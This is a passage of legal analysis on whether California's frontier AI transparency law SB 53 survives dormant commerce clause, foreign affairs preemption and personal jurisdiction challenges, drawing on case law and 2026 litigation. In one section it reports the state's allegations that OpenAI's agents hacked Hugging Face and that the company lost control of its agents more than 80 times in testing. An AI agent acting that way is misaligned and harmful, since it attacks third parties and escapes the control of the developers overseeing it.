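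If the same justices heard a case about SB 53, a challenger would need all four of them and one more. Barrett might join them, since deaths and property damage are easier to compare with compliance costs than the suffering of pigs is. Sotomayor and Kagan would first want proof of a substantial burden. The four aren't certain votes either, because Roberts relied on allegations that the pork law would disrupt the whole national market, including farms that sold nothing in California. The size of the burden matters most for every justice a challenger could hope to win.

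The Ninth Circuit, where a federal challenge would probably be heard first, takes a similar approach. In *National Association of Optometrists & Opticians v. Harris* (2012), it upheld California rules that kept optician chains from offering eye exams in their stores. The court held that judges need not examine a law's benefits unless its burden on interstate commerce is significant. It said an even-handed law usually imposes a significant burden only when states have inconsistent rules for an activity that needs a single national system.

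### What compliance costs

Reliable public estimates of what SB 53 costs developers are hard to find. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a company needs 20 more full-time staff at $500,000 each and $5 million of outside advice, for a total of $15 million a year. That would be 3% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold, and about 0.1% for SpaceX, xAI's parent. The pork producers lost even though they alleged a much larger proportional increase, measured against production costs rather than revenue.

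The true figure is probably lower, because only the costs that SB 53 adds should count. Microsoft, Amazon and xAI already had safety frameworks, and model cards are common, so for such companies SB 53 mainly adds the quarterly summaries, the incident reports, the whistleblower channel and the legal risk of breaking their published promises. The legal risk may be the largest of these. A company that has promised to run a certain test before every release might delay a model nationwide to finish it, although it could have promised less.

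Not every cost to a company counts as a burden on interstate commerce. In *Exxon*, the Supreme Court upheld Maryland's gas station law and explained that the commerce clause protects the interstate market, not particular firms in it. If SB 53 raised xAI's legal costs but left Americans with the same choice of models at the same prices, a challenger would have little evidence of such a burden.

Frazier's point that a developer can't easily train a separate model for California has some merit. Bruce Church, by contrast, could have packed some melons in Arizona and others in California. A developer that objects to SB 53 can't sell an exempt version in California, so it must either comply or give up a market of about 39 million people. But SB 53 doesn't require changes to the model itself, and a framework costs the same to write whether the model has 39 million potential users or 340 million.

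The more serious burden comes from many states passing their own laws. Each new law brings its own definitions, deadlines and reporting office, and a company has to check all of them whenever it releases a model. Colorado's governor and attorney general conceded the problem, warning that a "state-by-state patchwork of regulation poses significant challenges" to the technology sector (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). They were talking about their own state's law on AI discrimination, which was much more intrusive than SB 53.

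### What California gains

The legislature found that careless development could lead to AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. It acknowledged that major developers had already made safety frameworks standard practice, but found that not all of them report consistently or in enough detail, and that the public needs mandatory reports.

A challenger would use that acknowledgment to argue that the act adds little safety, because the companies were publishing frameworks anyway. But voluntary publication also weakens the challenger's claim of burden, since a company can hardly call it a heavy burden to produce a document it already publishes. The act also requires companies to keep publishing, whereas they could drop a voluntary framework in a bad year.

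Events in 2026 give California better evidence than it had when it passed the act. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that July, the state sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If these allegations are true, the danger the legislature described is neither speculative nor confined to poorly resourced companies.

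The same episode exposes a weakness in SB 53. State officials said the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold, and the Attorney General had to use subpoenas to seek the details. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, according to the state, OpenAI answered with little more than public information and redacted messages. Although a law that missed the year's most notorious AI incident is not an impressive safety measure, it may still satisfy *Pike*, which doesn't require a state to solve a problem completely.

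Courts sometimes reject a safety justification. In *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981), the Supreme Court struck down Iowa's ban on 65-foot double trailers after trial evidence showed they were about as safe as the shorter trucks Iowa allowed. The ban also forced trucking companies to drive around the state or change vehicles at the border. SB 53 imposes no comparable burden, and claims about its benefits are much harder to disprove than claims about road accidents.

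Rough arithmetic suggests that the act's benefit lies almost entirely in preventing rare, very large disasters. If ten large developers each spent $15 million a year on compliance, the total would be $150 million a year. To justify that spending by preventing incidents that each cost Californians $1 billion, the act would have to prevent one about every seven years, which is a lot to expect of a disclosure law. For a catastrophe that cost them $100 billion, lowering the yearly probability by 0.15 percentage points would be enough. A judge would be unlikely to attempt this calculation, and would more likely defer to the legislature's view of how much spending the reduction in risk justifies.

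The objection that catastrophic risk is national has legal force because *Pike* counts only local benefits. In *Edgar*, the Court held that Illinois had no legitimate interest in protecting shareholders who lived elsewhere, so protecting them could not help justify the state's takeover law. California likewise can't defend SB 53 by citing lives it might save in other states.

A danger to the whole country is also a danger to California, where more than one in ten Americans live. States have always regulated hazards that cross their borders, such as infectious disease and air pollution. The objection that the danger is national shows only that Congress might regulate it better, which isn't the question under *Pike*. The objection is stronger against the duty to summarize internal use, since Californians gain little from a Texas company's summaries unless the risks could plausibly reach them.

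### Complying with three states at once

A state law can violate the commerce clause if it conflicts with other states' laws, even when each law is reasonable alone. Illinois once required trucks to have curved mudguards, while Arkansas required straight ones. A truck crossing between the two states had to stop and change its mudguards, and in *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959) the Supreme Court struck down the Illinois rule. SB 53 could raise the same problem if it conflicts with New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315, the other two frontier AI laws.

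The main duties of the three laws do not conflict as the mudguard rules did. Each law requires a developer to publish how it manages catastrophic risk, and none forbids publishing more than the state requires, so one framework can cover all three. The deadlines for reporting incidents differ, but a company can follow the shortest. California ordinarily allows 15 days from discovery, and New York allows 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A company that reports to both states within New York's deadline should also meet California's, except in an emergency, when California allows only 24 hours.

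Differing definitions are more of a nuisance, because an event may be reportable in one state and not in another. A developer that reported everything everywhere would give regulators a lot of information they hadn't asked for, but it can avoid that by keeping three checklists. National companies already do this kind of work routinely to comply with different state rules on data breaches, insurance and employment.

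Illinois also requires an audit, which SB 53 does not. An audit costs money and gives outsiders access to sensitive work, but a developer can undergo one and still comply with SB 53. The burden comes from Illinois's law, not SB 53, so a company that found it excessive would have to sue Illinois. The two laws could interact to a developer's disadvantage in one way. If an auditor working under the Illinois law found that a company had ignored its own framework, California's Attorney General could use the finding as evidence that the company violated SB 53.

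SB 53 can reduce duplication with federal rules, but not with other states' rules. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal incident-reporting standard as equivalent to California's, and developers can then choose to follow the federal one. This also helps the state under *Pike*, where courts consider whether a less burdensome alternative exists.

State laws could still conflict. If New York required a developer to publish test results that Illinois ordered it to keep secret, or if two states demanded different behavior from the same model, the case would look much more like *Bibb*. Because the three laws are similar in design, a challenger would be relying on laws that other states might pass later.

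### What the federal government has done

The Trump administration has promised to bring this kind of claim. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the US Attorney General to create an AI Litigation Task Force. Its "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, on grounds that include unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State AI Regulation* (2026). Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the task force on 9 January 2026, as Mondaq's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* reported.

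The order doesn't invalidate any state law. A president can tell federal lawyers which cases to bring, but only a court or Congress can stop California from enforcing a statute it has validly passed.

The order also gave the Commerce Department until 11 March 2026 to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. According to Cooper and colleagues, the department still hadn't published it by 29 April. The list has to include laws that might compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, so SB 53 would be an obvious candidate. Listing SB 53 would signal that a federal lawsuit against California was more likely, but it wouldn't change anyone's legal duties.

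### xAI's suits

xAI has done more than the government to test state AI laws. On 9 April 2026 it sued to block Colorado's AI Act, which aimed to prevent discrimination by systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. It pleaded four grounds, according to Cooper and colleagues: free speech, vagueness, equal protection, and a commerce clause claim that Colorado was regulating people outside the state and burdening interstate commerce. The last is close to the claim a Texas developer could bring against SB 53.

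The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April. It was the first time the department had intervened in a challenge to a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Its complaint made only an equal protection claim and didn't mention the law's effects on interstate commerce, even though the executive order had put the interstate commerce theory first. The department can't simply reuse its equal protection argument against California's SB 53, which has nothing to do with discrimination.

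The Colorado case then stalled. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted a pause that all sides had requested (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026). It protects alleged violations from penalties until 14 days after a ruling on a preliminary injunction, a temporary order blocking a law while the case proceeds. On 14 May, Colorado repealed the act and replaced it with one that takes effect on 1 January 2027 (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). Enforcement was still suspended in early October, when the state was preparing a hearing on rules for the new act (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026). No judge appears to have ruled on the commerce clause claim, and the repeal may mean that none ever will.

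xAI's suit over AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data, has gone further. The company filed it on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that the law compels speech, destroys the value of trade secrets and is too vague, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. It brought no commerce clause claim. Such a claim would have been weak, since AB 2013 applies only to systems that are available to Californians.

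On 4 March 2026, federal district judge Jesus G. Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law while the case continued, finding that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). xAI appealed. On 18 November it asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse the ruling, and the court had published no decision by 28 November (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026).

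The parties mostly argue about how demanding a test the judges should apply. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. Judge Bernal used an intermediate test, and California is asking for a more lenient one. Transformer quotes opponents of the suit who think xAI will probably lose but fear that a broad ruling in its favor could endanger SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. They are right to worry more about this case than about *Pike*, under which courts strike down only laws whose burdens are clearly excessive. If the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to compelled disclosures about AI, California would have to defend SB 53's reports under a much harder test. Developers in California could use that ruling as easily as those in other states.

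In a third case, xAI challenged a Minnesota law in July 2026 against software that generates fake nude images of people, again on free speech grounds. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the court refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law's passage to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so a developer that now asked for an emergency order against it would have to explain a much longer delay.

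### Whether anyone has sued over SB 53

As of early December 2026, no company, trade group or federal agency appears to have challenged SB 53 in court. Large developers have some reason not to, since complying costs them little and suing to keep their safety practices secret would attract unwelcome attention.

Several related disputes do not test the act's validity. In February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, which the company denied, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). The accusation was not a lawsuit. In November, four nonprofits sued five leading developers in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) rests on a different statute, as its title indicates, and the plaintiffs want more restraint on AI companies.

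The state's own suit against OpenAI is the most likely of these to lead to a ruling on SB 53, but only indirectly. The title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The state could base an unfair competition claim on violations of SB 53, and OpenAI could then argue that the act is unconstitutional. The suit would still be a poor test of the act's reach outside California because OpenAI is based in San Francisco.

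### Whether Congress has displaced state law

Congress could make *Pike* irrelevant by passing a statute that overrides state AI laws, but it has so far declined to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defense bill and failed. Thirty-six state attorneys general had written to Congress to oppose that attempt, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up for States’ Authority* (2025).

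Two House members, one from each party, later released a draft bill that offers a possible compromise. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks while barring states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Those words would probably displace SB 53's duties on training and internal use. California could argue that the transparency report requirement survives, because it applies only when a developer releases a model.

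As of early December 2026, three major proposals to regulate frontier AI were pending in Congress: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in the newsletter Transformer. None would override stronger state laws.

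Even if one of these bills passed, a developer could still bring a *Pike* claim. The Supreme Court requires Congress to be unmistakably clear when it authorizes a state to burden interstate commerce, and a clause that merely leaves state law in place usually isn't enough. In *New England Power v. New Hampshire* (1982), New Hampshire relied on such a clause to justify keeping cheap hydroelectric power for its own residents. The Court held that the clause preserved whatever lawful authority the state already had and gave it no new power over interstate commerce. Challengers would also have a new argument, because California would gain less from its own reports once a federal regulator was collecting similar ones.

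## Whether California may regulate foreign developers

A developer in Paris or Hangzhou could make the same commerce clause arguments against SB 53 as a developer in Texas, plus two others. Courts apply stricter limits to state laws that burden commerce with foreign nations. Separately, foreign affairs preemption bars state laws that interfere with the federal government's conduct of foreign relations. Neither doctrine is likely to protect a foreign company that sells a frontier model in California, as long as the state treats it like an American one. That could change if the Attorney General singled out Chinese companies, or if the United States and China made an agreement on AI safety.

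### Speaking with one voice

The Commerce Clause gives Congress power over both interstate and foreign commerce, but a state that burdens foreign commerce can provoke retaliation against other states. If California burdens a Texas company, federal courts can resolve the dispute. No court has that authority over a dispute between California and Japan, and Japan may respond by penalizing exporters in Ohio. The Supreme Court raised a similar concern in *Chy Lung v. Freeman* (1876), a case about bonds that California demanded for Chinese immigrants. If such a dispute led to war, the Court asked, "would California alone suffer, or all the Union?"

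The Supreme Court turned this concern into a test in *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979). Local governments in California had taxed cargo containers belonging to six Japanese shipping companies, charging more than $550,000 over three years. The tax applied to containers present in the state on 1 March. A container stayed for less than three weeks on average, but some were always there. Japan already taxed the same containers at their full value and didn't tax American containers passing through its ports.

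The U.S. Supreme Court assumed that the tax would have been valid if the containers had moved only between states. Because they moved in foreign commerce, it also asked whether the tax created a substantial risk of international double taxation and whether it kept the federal government from speaking "with one voice" on foreign trade. The tax failed both tests. The Court has no power to make Japan tax only its share of a container's value, as it can with American states. Japan also had good reason to retaliate, and retaliation over California's tax would have hurt American shipping in general.

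Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's opinion in *Barclays Bank PLC v. Franchise Tax Bd.* (1994) gave the *Japan Line* test a narrower role. Read broadly, the test would endanger any state law that a foreign government disliked. California taxed each multinational group on a percentage of its worldwide income, which it found by averaging the percentages of the group's payroll, property and sales that were in the state. A group that earned $10 billion worldwide and had 1% of its payroll, 2% of its property and 3% of its sales in California would owe tax there on $200 million. Barclays, a British bank with more than 220 companies in some 60 countries, objected that only three of those companies did business in the United States.

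Other governments objected too. The State Department told California's governor in 1986 that it had received complaints from "virtually every developed country in the world", and the British Parliament passed a law allowing retaliation against American companies. The Supreme Court still upheld the tax. Congress had studied the practice for three decades and considered many bills to ban it, but passed none. Officials in the Reagan and Bush administrations had opposed the tax in letters and court briefs, but the Constitution gives power over foreign commerce to Congress. Ginsburg wrote that Congress, by declining to act, had left the matter to the states.

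After *Barclays*, a protest from the Chinese or French government would not be enough to invalidate SB 53, and neither would a letter from the White House, at least under the foreign commerce doctrine. California can also point out that Congress has declined to override state AI laws, most clearly in the Senate's 99-to-1 vote in 2025. That vote is weaker evidence than the record in *Barclays*, because it came before SB 53 passed and did not specifically concern foreign companies.

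Foreign developers would also find it hard to show the kind of double burden that mattered in *Japan Line*. A container's owner pays twice when two countries tax its whole value, but a developer may be able to give two countries the same safety document. Mistral, the French developer, could reuse much of what it writes for European regulators. Translation and legal advice cost money, but courts will want evidence of how much. Barclays said that complying with California's rules would take an accounting system costing more than $5 million to build and $2 million a year to run. But one of the two Barclays companies in the case had spent between $900 and $1,250 a year shortly before the period in dispute, because California accepted reasonable approximations.

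### When state law becomes foreign policy

Foreign affairs preemption can apply even when a state law doesn't burden trade. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968) concerned an Oregon resident who died in 1962 without a will and whose only heirs lived in East Germany. Oregon let foreigners abroad inherit only if, among other conditions, their government wouldn't confiscate the property and Americans could inherit in their country. To apply these conditions, state judges had to examine how communist governments worked, and some criticized those governments in their rulings.

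Justice William Douglas wrote for the Court that Oregon had intruded into a field the Constitution reserves for the federal government. He did so even though the federal government had told the Court that the law didn't unduly interfere with U.S. diplomacy. Justice John Marshall Harlan preferred a narrower rule, under which courts would strike down a state law on a traditional state subject only if it conflicted with federal policy.

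*Zschernig* is thus an exception to the usual principle, stated by Rubenstein, that federal law can displace state law but the absence of federal law cannot. The exception may be small, since the Supreme Court has rarely used it, but the Ninth Circuit has been more willing to apply it. In *Movsesian v. Victoria Versicherung* (2012), an enlarged panel struck down a California law that gave heirs of Armenian genocide victims more time to sue insurers. The panel found that the law's real purpose was to take a position on foreign policy, and it didn't require a conflict with any express federal policy.

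Massachusetts barred its agencies from buying from companies that did business with Burma, and three months later Congress passed its own sanctions, which the president could adjust. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that federal law overrode the state law, even though both governments wanted to put pressure on Burma's military rulers. Justice David Souter, writing for seven justices, said that a conflict with federal law is enough to invalidate a state law even if Congress never expressly overrides it. Because Massachusetts kept up its pressure whatever Burma did, the president had less to offer in negotiations. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's commentary *Foreign Affairs Federalism and Well-Meaning Mischief* (2000) noted that this narrow ground left the larger constitutional questions open.

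### The Holocaust insurance law

The case closest to SB 53 is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), which also concerned a California disclosure law. Many European insurers had never paid out on policies held by Jews whom the Nazis murdered or drove into exile. In 1999 California ordered every insurer doing business in the state to disclose the policies that it or any related company had sold in Europe and that were in force between 1920 and 1945. The state would put the information in a public registry, and an insurer that refused to disclose would lose its license.

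Meanwhile, the Clinton administration was negotiating a voluntary settlement. Germany agreed in July 2000 to create a fund of 10 billion marks, half from its government and half from German companies. In return, the companies expected some protection from American lawsuits. An international commission would handle the insurance claims. Deputy Treasury Secretary Stuart Eizenstat had warned California that its law could wreck both efforts, but the state's insurance commissioner told companies to make the required disclosures, leave California or lose their licenses.

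The Supreme Court struck the law down by five votes to four. Justice Souter acknowledged that the agreements with Germany and Austria did not expressly override state law. But he found that the law conflicted with the president's policy of encouraging voluntary cooperation, because California was using compulsion on the same companies over the same claims.

Justice Ginsburg dissented, pointing out that the law required only disclosure, which the agreements didn't mention, and that a survivor who learned of a policy through California's registry could take the claim to the commission. The commission needed help, having resolved only 797 of 77,000 claims by November 2001. She would have kept the law unless the president had spoken clearly against it in a formal agreement or something similar. Her argument about the text of the agreements is persuasive, but courts are bound by the majority's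 answer that a state can undermine a diplomatic arrangement without contradicting any sentence in it.

### Comparing the insurance law with SB 53

| Feature | Insurance law (1999) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must disclose | Insurers doing business in California | Frontier developers, with no stated link to California |
| Information | Old policies, for a public registry | Current safety practices, partly public; incidents and internal-use risks, confidentially to the state |
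| Related companies | Their policies count too, even from before the companies were related | Their revenue counts toward the $500 million threshold, but the developer alone has the duties |
| Records held abroad | Nearly all of them | Most of them, if the developer is foreign |
| Target | Policies issued in Europe | Models from any country |
| Penalty | Loss of the license to do business | Up to $1 million per violation |
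| Conflicting federal policy | Agreements with Germany and Austria, backed by letters to California | None specific to safety disclosure |

California can't defend SB 53 on the ground that it mostly demands documents. The insurance law also mostly demanded documents, and the U.S. Supreme Court majority treated forced disclosure as a form of economic pressure. The insurance rules' definition of an affiliate, quoted in a footnote to the Court's opinion, is also essentially the same as SB 53's.

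But the two laws treat affiliates differently. An insurer in Los Angeles had to obtain records from a sister company in Milan, including records from decades before the two were related. Under SB 53, High-Flyer's revenue could count toward DeepSeek's, but the hedge fund wouldn't have to publish anything. The Attorney General might still need High-Flyer's accounts to prove that DeepSeek was large enough to penalize.

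California may be able to regulate a foreign developer even if the developer keeps its records abroad. In *Garamendi*, the location of the records made the conflict worse because Germany objected that publishing every policy would violate its privacy law. Chinese rules that block disclosure could cause a similar conflict over SB 53. But Souter contrasted the insurance law with ordinary "blue sky" laws, which require companies to inform investors before selling them securities. A foreign company that sells shares in California must also make disclosures, and much of what it discloses happened elsewhere. SB 53 resembles those laws more than it resembles the insurance law, at least when a developer sells its model in California.

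SB 53's purpose also counts in its favor. Souter suggested that courts could weigh the strength of a state's interest when deciding how serious a conflict with federal policy must be to preempt a state law. He doubted that insurance policies issued in Europe at least 55 years earlier showed much about how reliable an insurer was for Californians now. By contrast, a model that Californians use today could harm them today, and protecting residents' safety is one of a state's most traditional functions. California's interest would be much weaker if the developer kept the model in Hangzhou.

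The insurance law was easier to defend in one respect, because it applied only to insurers licensed in California. A federal district judge found that it was within the state's territorial power for that reason. SB 53's text has no such limit, although the local-conduct reading would supply one. The Ninth Circuit rejected the insurers' claim that the law violated the foreign commerce clause. The Supreme Court did not decide that claim because foreign affairs preemption was enough to resolve the case.

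### Federal measures on Chinese AI

Most of the differences between the two laws help California. The most important is that the insurance law conflicted with an established federal policy. A Chinese developer would need to point to a similar policy on AI, and recent federal measures don't establish one.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The advisory expresses a federal view about copying but does not address whether those companies should publish safety frameworks or report accidents. A company could both stop distilling American models and obey SB 53.

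The chip rule that took effect on 19 November is legally binding. It requires a license for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule governs who may use American chips, while SB 53 governs what developers must disclose about their models, regardless of which chips they used. A conflict would be easier to find if the Commerce Department began granting licenses in exchange for safety commitments. California could then be requiring a second set of commitments from companies that thought their federal commitments were enough.

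A developer might instead rely on the broader policy in President Trump's AI order of January 2025, which, as Rubenstein notes, aimed to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" through deregulation. A Chinese developer would have trouble arguing that exempting it from SB 53 served that goal. A French or Canadian developer would have a slightly stronger argument, but a general ambition isn't the kind of policy that preempted California's law in *Garamendi*. In *United States v. California* (2020), a federal judge in Sacramento rejected the first Trump administration's claim that California's carbon trading arrangement with Quebec interfered with American climate diplomacy. The judge found that the president's plan to leave the Paris Agreement and seek a better one didn't amount to an express policy that the arrangement contradicted.

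### Treating Alibaba like Google

Suppose that Alibaba and Google each train a frontier model, sell access to it in Los Angeles and publish no transparency report, and the Attorney General sues both for the same penalty. Neither doctrine should protect Alibaba, because the state would be applying a safety law to a product sold in California, without discriminating against foreign companies or contradicting federal policy. China might retaliate by making American developers report to Beijing, but the Supreme Court upheld California's tax on Barclays even though Britain had threatened to retaliate.

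Other claims could be harder, even in an impartial case. The Attorney General might allege that Alibaba's framework was misleading about the security of its unreleased model weights, because Chinese security agencies could order the company to hand them over. To decide that claim, a California judge would have to determine how much power those agencies have and how they use it. In *Zschernig*, the Supreme Court condemned "minute inquiries concerning the actual administration of foreign law", and this would be one. A single such inquiry probably wouldn't make the suit unconstitutional, since courts often have to interpret foreign law in commercial cases. The risk would grow if the question came up in every case against a Chinese developer. A claim over a missing report would be safer, because the judge wouldn't have to examine how the Chinese government works.

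California's authority to require summaries of internal use is more doubtful. If Alibaba used an unreleased model only in Hangzhou, its main objection would be the same as a Texas company's, that California was regulating conduct outside its borders. Alibaba could also argue that such demands provoke other governments and bring California little benefit.

### Suing only Chinese developers

If the Attorney General enforced SB 53 only against Chinese companies, that enforcement would be much harder to defend in court, even though the statute itself is neutral. Courts consider how a state applies a law as well as its text. In *Clark v. Allen* (1947), the Supreme Court upheld a California inheritance law, judging it on its face. Two decades later, in *Zschernig*, the Court ruled against a similar Oregon law because the justices had seen how state judges were applying such laws.

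Federal officials' own hostility to Chinese AI companies wouldn't help California. Massachusetts lost in *Crosby* even though Congress also opposed Burma's government. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that American and Chinese officials discussed distillation in talks that July. If the president wanted to offer Chinese companies better treatment in exchange for concessions, a Californian campaign against those companies would make the offer less valuable.

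The campaign could also violate the commerce clause, which forbids discrimination against foreign commerce. In *Kraft General Foods v. Iowa* (1992), the Supreme Court struck down an Iowa tax that treated dividends from foreign subsidiaries worse than dividends from domestic ones. A Chinese developer could raise these arguments in its defense despite its foreign ownership. Japanese shippers, East German heirs and European insurers all won cases of this kind.

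Proving that the Attorney General had singled out Chinese companies would be difficult, though. A single suit against ByteDance would be weak evidence, particularly if ByteDance were the only developer that had published nothing. Courts generally presume that prosecutors choose their cases for proper reasons, so the company would need to point to an American developer that had committed a similar violation and not been sued. Public statements that the purpose was to punish Beijing would help its case a great deal. California's 2026 suit against OpenAI is useful evidence that the state treats developers evenly, although it brought that case under other laws. If a court found improper targeting, it could dismiss the suits against the Chinese companies and leave SB 53 in force.

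### An agreement with China

Suppose the United States and China agree that each country's developers will report serious AI incidents to their own government within 72 hours, and that the governments will share the reports in confidence. If the agreement expressly overrode state reporting laws and was otherwise valid, California would lose. Souter called that situation "straightforward" in *Garamendi*, though Ginsburg disagreed even on that point.

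An agreement that didn't mention state law would be harder to apply. Alibaba would argue that the president had chosen a confidential channel between governments, and that California was trying to get the same information directly by threatening a penalty. That is close to the "iron fist" the Supreme Court objected to in *Garamendi*. California's best answer would be that its incident reports are confidential too, and that reporting to California doesn't stop a company from reporting to Beijing. That answer would fail if China had agreed to share information only on the condition that its companies dealt with no other American authority.

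The legal form of the agreement would also matter. A treaty approved by the Senate, or an agreement that Congress authorized, would put Alibaba in a strong position. An agreement the president made alone might not be enough. President George W. Bush told state courts to follow an international court's ruling on Mexican prisoners, but in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that he couldn't impose this on Texas by himself. The Court described *Garamendi* and similar precedents as concerning a narrow category of agreements that settle civil claims. Rules for reporting future AI incidents don't settle claims about past wrongs, so California could argue that the president needed Congress, though a court might hesitate to disrupt an agreement with China on a matter of national security.

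Even a binding agreement would override only the duties that conflicted with it. The hypothetical agreement here would affect critical safety incident reports but not the transparency report, because neither government had promised anything about what companies tell their customers. The Office of Emergency Services could reduce the conflict by using its power to accept an equivalent federal reporting standard in place of California's. That power covers federal laws, regulations and guidance, so a federal agency might first have to turn the agreement into domestic rules. If no agency did, Alibaba might have to report only to the Chinese government, while Google would still have to report the same kind of incident to California.

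## When a California court has power over an outside developer

Even if SB 53 covers an outside developer and the Constitution lets California regulate it, the Attorney General still needs a court with power over that company. A California court would probably have this power, called personal jurisdiction, over a developer that sells a frontier model to thousands of Californians, at least in a suit about that model. The state's argument for jurisdiction is much weaker if the developer only posts open weights on another company's website. California law lets state courts go as far as the Constitution permits, so the only limits come from the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process.

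### Where a company is at home

The modern rules come from *International Shoe v. Washington* (1945), in which Washington State demanded unemployment fund payments from a shoe manufacturer in Missouri. The company had no office in Washington, but about a dozen of its salesmen lived and worked there, and the state wanted payments on their earnings. The Supreme Court ruled for the state, holding that a company with "certain minimum contacts" in a state can be sued there if the suit is otherwise fair. A suit for SB 53's penalty against an outside developer would also be a state's attempt to collect money from an outside company.

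Courts distinguish two kinds of personal jurisdiction. *General jurisdiction* lets a court hear any claim against a company, even one about events in another country. A company is normally subject to it only where it is "at home", meaning where it is incorporated and where it is headquartered.

In *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), 22 residents of Argentina sued the German carmaker in California, alleging that its Argentine subsidiary had helped the military dictatorship kidnap, torture and kill workers. Daimler's American distributor had a regional office in Costa Mesa and was the largest supplier of luxury cars to the Californian market. The Supreme Court held that Daimler was not at home in California even if all the distributor's activities there counted as Daimler's. It reasoned that a company that operates in many places can hardly be at home in all of them.

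Microsoft and Amazon are therefore not at home in California, however many people they employ there. xAI might be at home there. Its parent, SpaceX, has its headquarters in Texas, but xAI still brings lawsuits under its own name, X.AI LLC. If its executives still run it from Palo Alto, a California court could hear any SB 53 claim against it, including one about a model it trained and used only in Tennessee.

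A state can also require companies to accept general jurisdiction when they register to do business there, as the Supreme Court allowed Pennsylvania to do in *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023). California doesn't treat registration as consent to general jurisdiction, so registering there wouldn't by itself subject an outside developer to it. The legislature could change that. A developer would surely argue that such a law burdened interstate commerce, an objection *Mallory* left open.

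### Claims connected to the state

For a company that isn't at home in California, the Attorney General needs *specific jurisdiction*. The company must have dealt with the state deliberately, and the claim must "arise out of or relate to" those dealings.

In *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a claim can be connected closely enough to a company's business in a state for courts there to hear it, even if that business didn't cause the claim. A Ford Explorer crashed in Montana, killing the driver, and a passenger in a Crown Victoria suffered brain damage in a crash in Minnesota. Ford had designed and built both cars elsewhere and first sold them in other states. It argued that it would have faced the same claims if it had never done business in Montana or Minnesota. The Court let both suits go ahead because Ford had advertised,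 sold and serviced those same models in the two states for years.

The Court contrasted those suits with *Bristol-Myers Squibb v. Superior Court* (2017). Hundreds of people from other states had sued a drug company in California over a blood thinner that they had neither bought nor taken there. The company had five research facilities and about 250 sales representatives in California, and had sold large quantities of the drug there. The California court still had no power over the out-of-state plaintiffs' claims, because nothing the company did in the state was connected to those claims.

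SB 53 claims could fall on either side of that line. A developer that sells a model in Los Angeles without a transparency report resembles Ford. If the same developer assesses the catastrophic risks of using an unreleased model in its Seattle offices but doesn't send California a summary, it looks more like Bristol-Myers, because it does extensive business in California but the claim is about something else. The Court in *Ford* also did not address a company that sells one model in a state and is sued there over another that it sells only elsewhere. A developer that sells an older model in California could face that kind of suit over a newer one.

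### The Shopify ruling

For almost thirty years, the Ninth Circuit has held that an online business deals deliberately with a state only if it does "something more" than run a website that people there can read. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), the court made that requirement much easier to meet.

Brandon Briskin, a Californian, used his iPhone to buy athletic wear from a California retailer. He did not know that Shopify, a Canadian company, was processing the payment. He alleged that Shopify installed tracking software on his phone, collected his data and sold profiles of shoppers. Shopify argued that it did not target any particular state because it served merchants everywhere and only 8% of them were in California.

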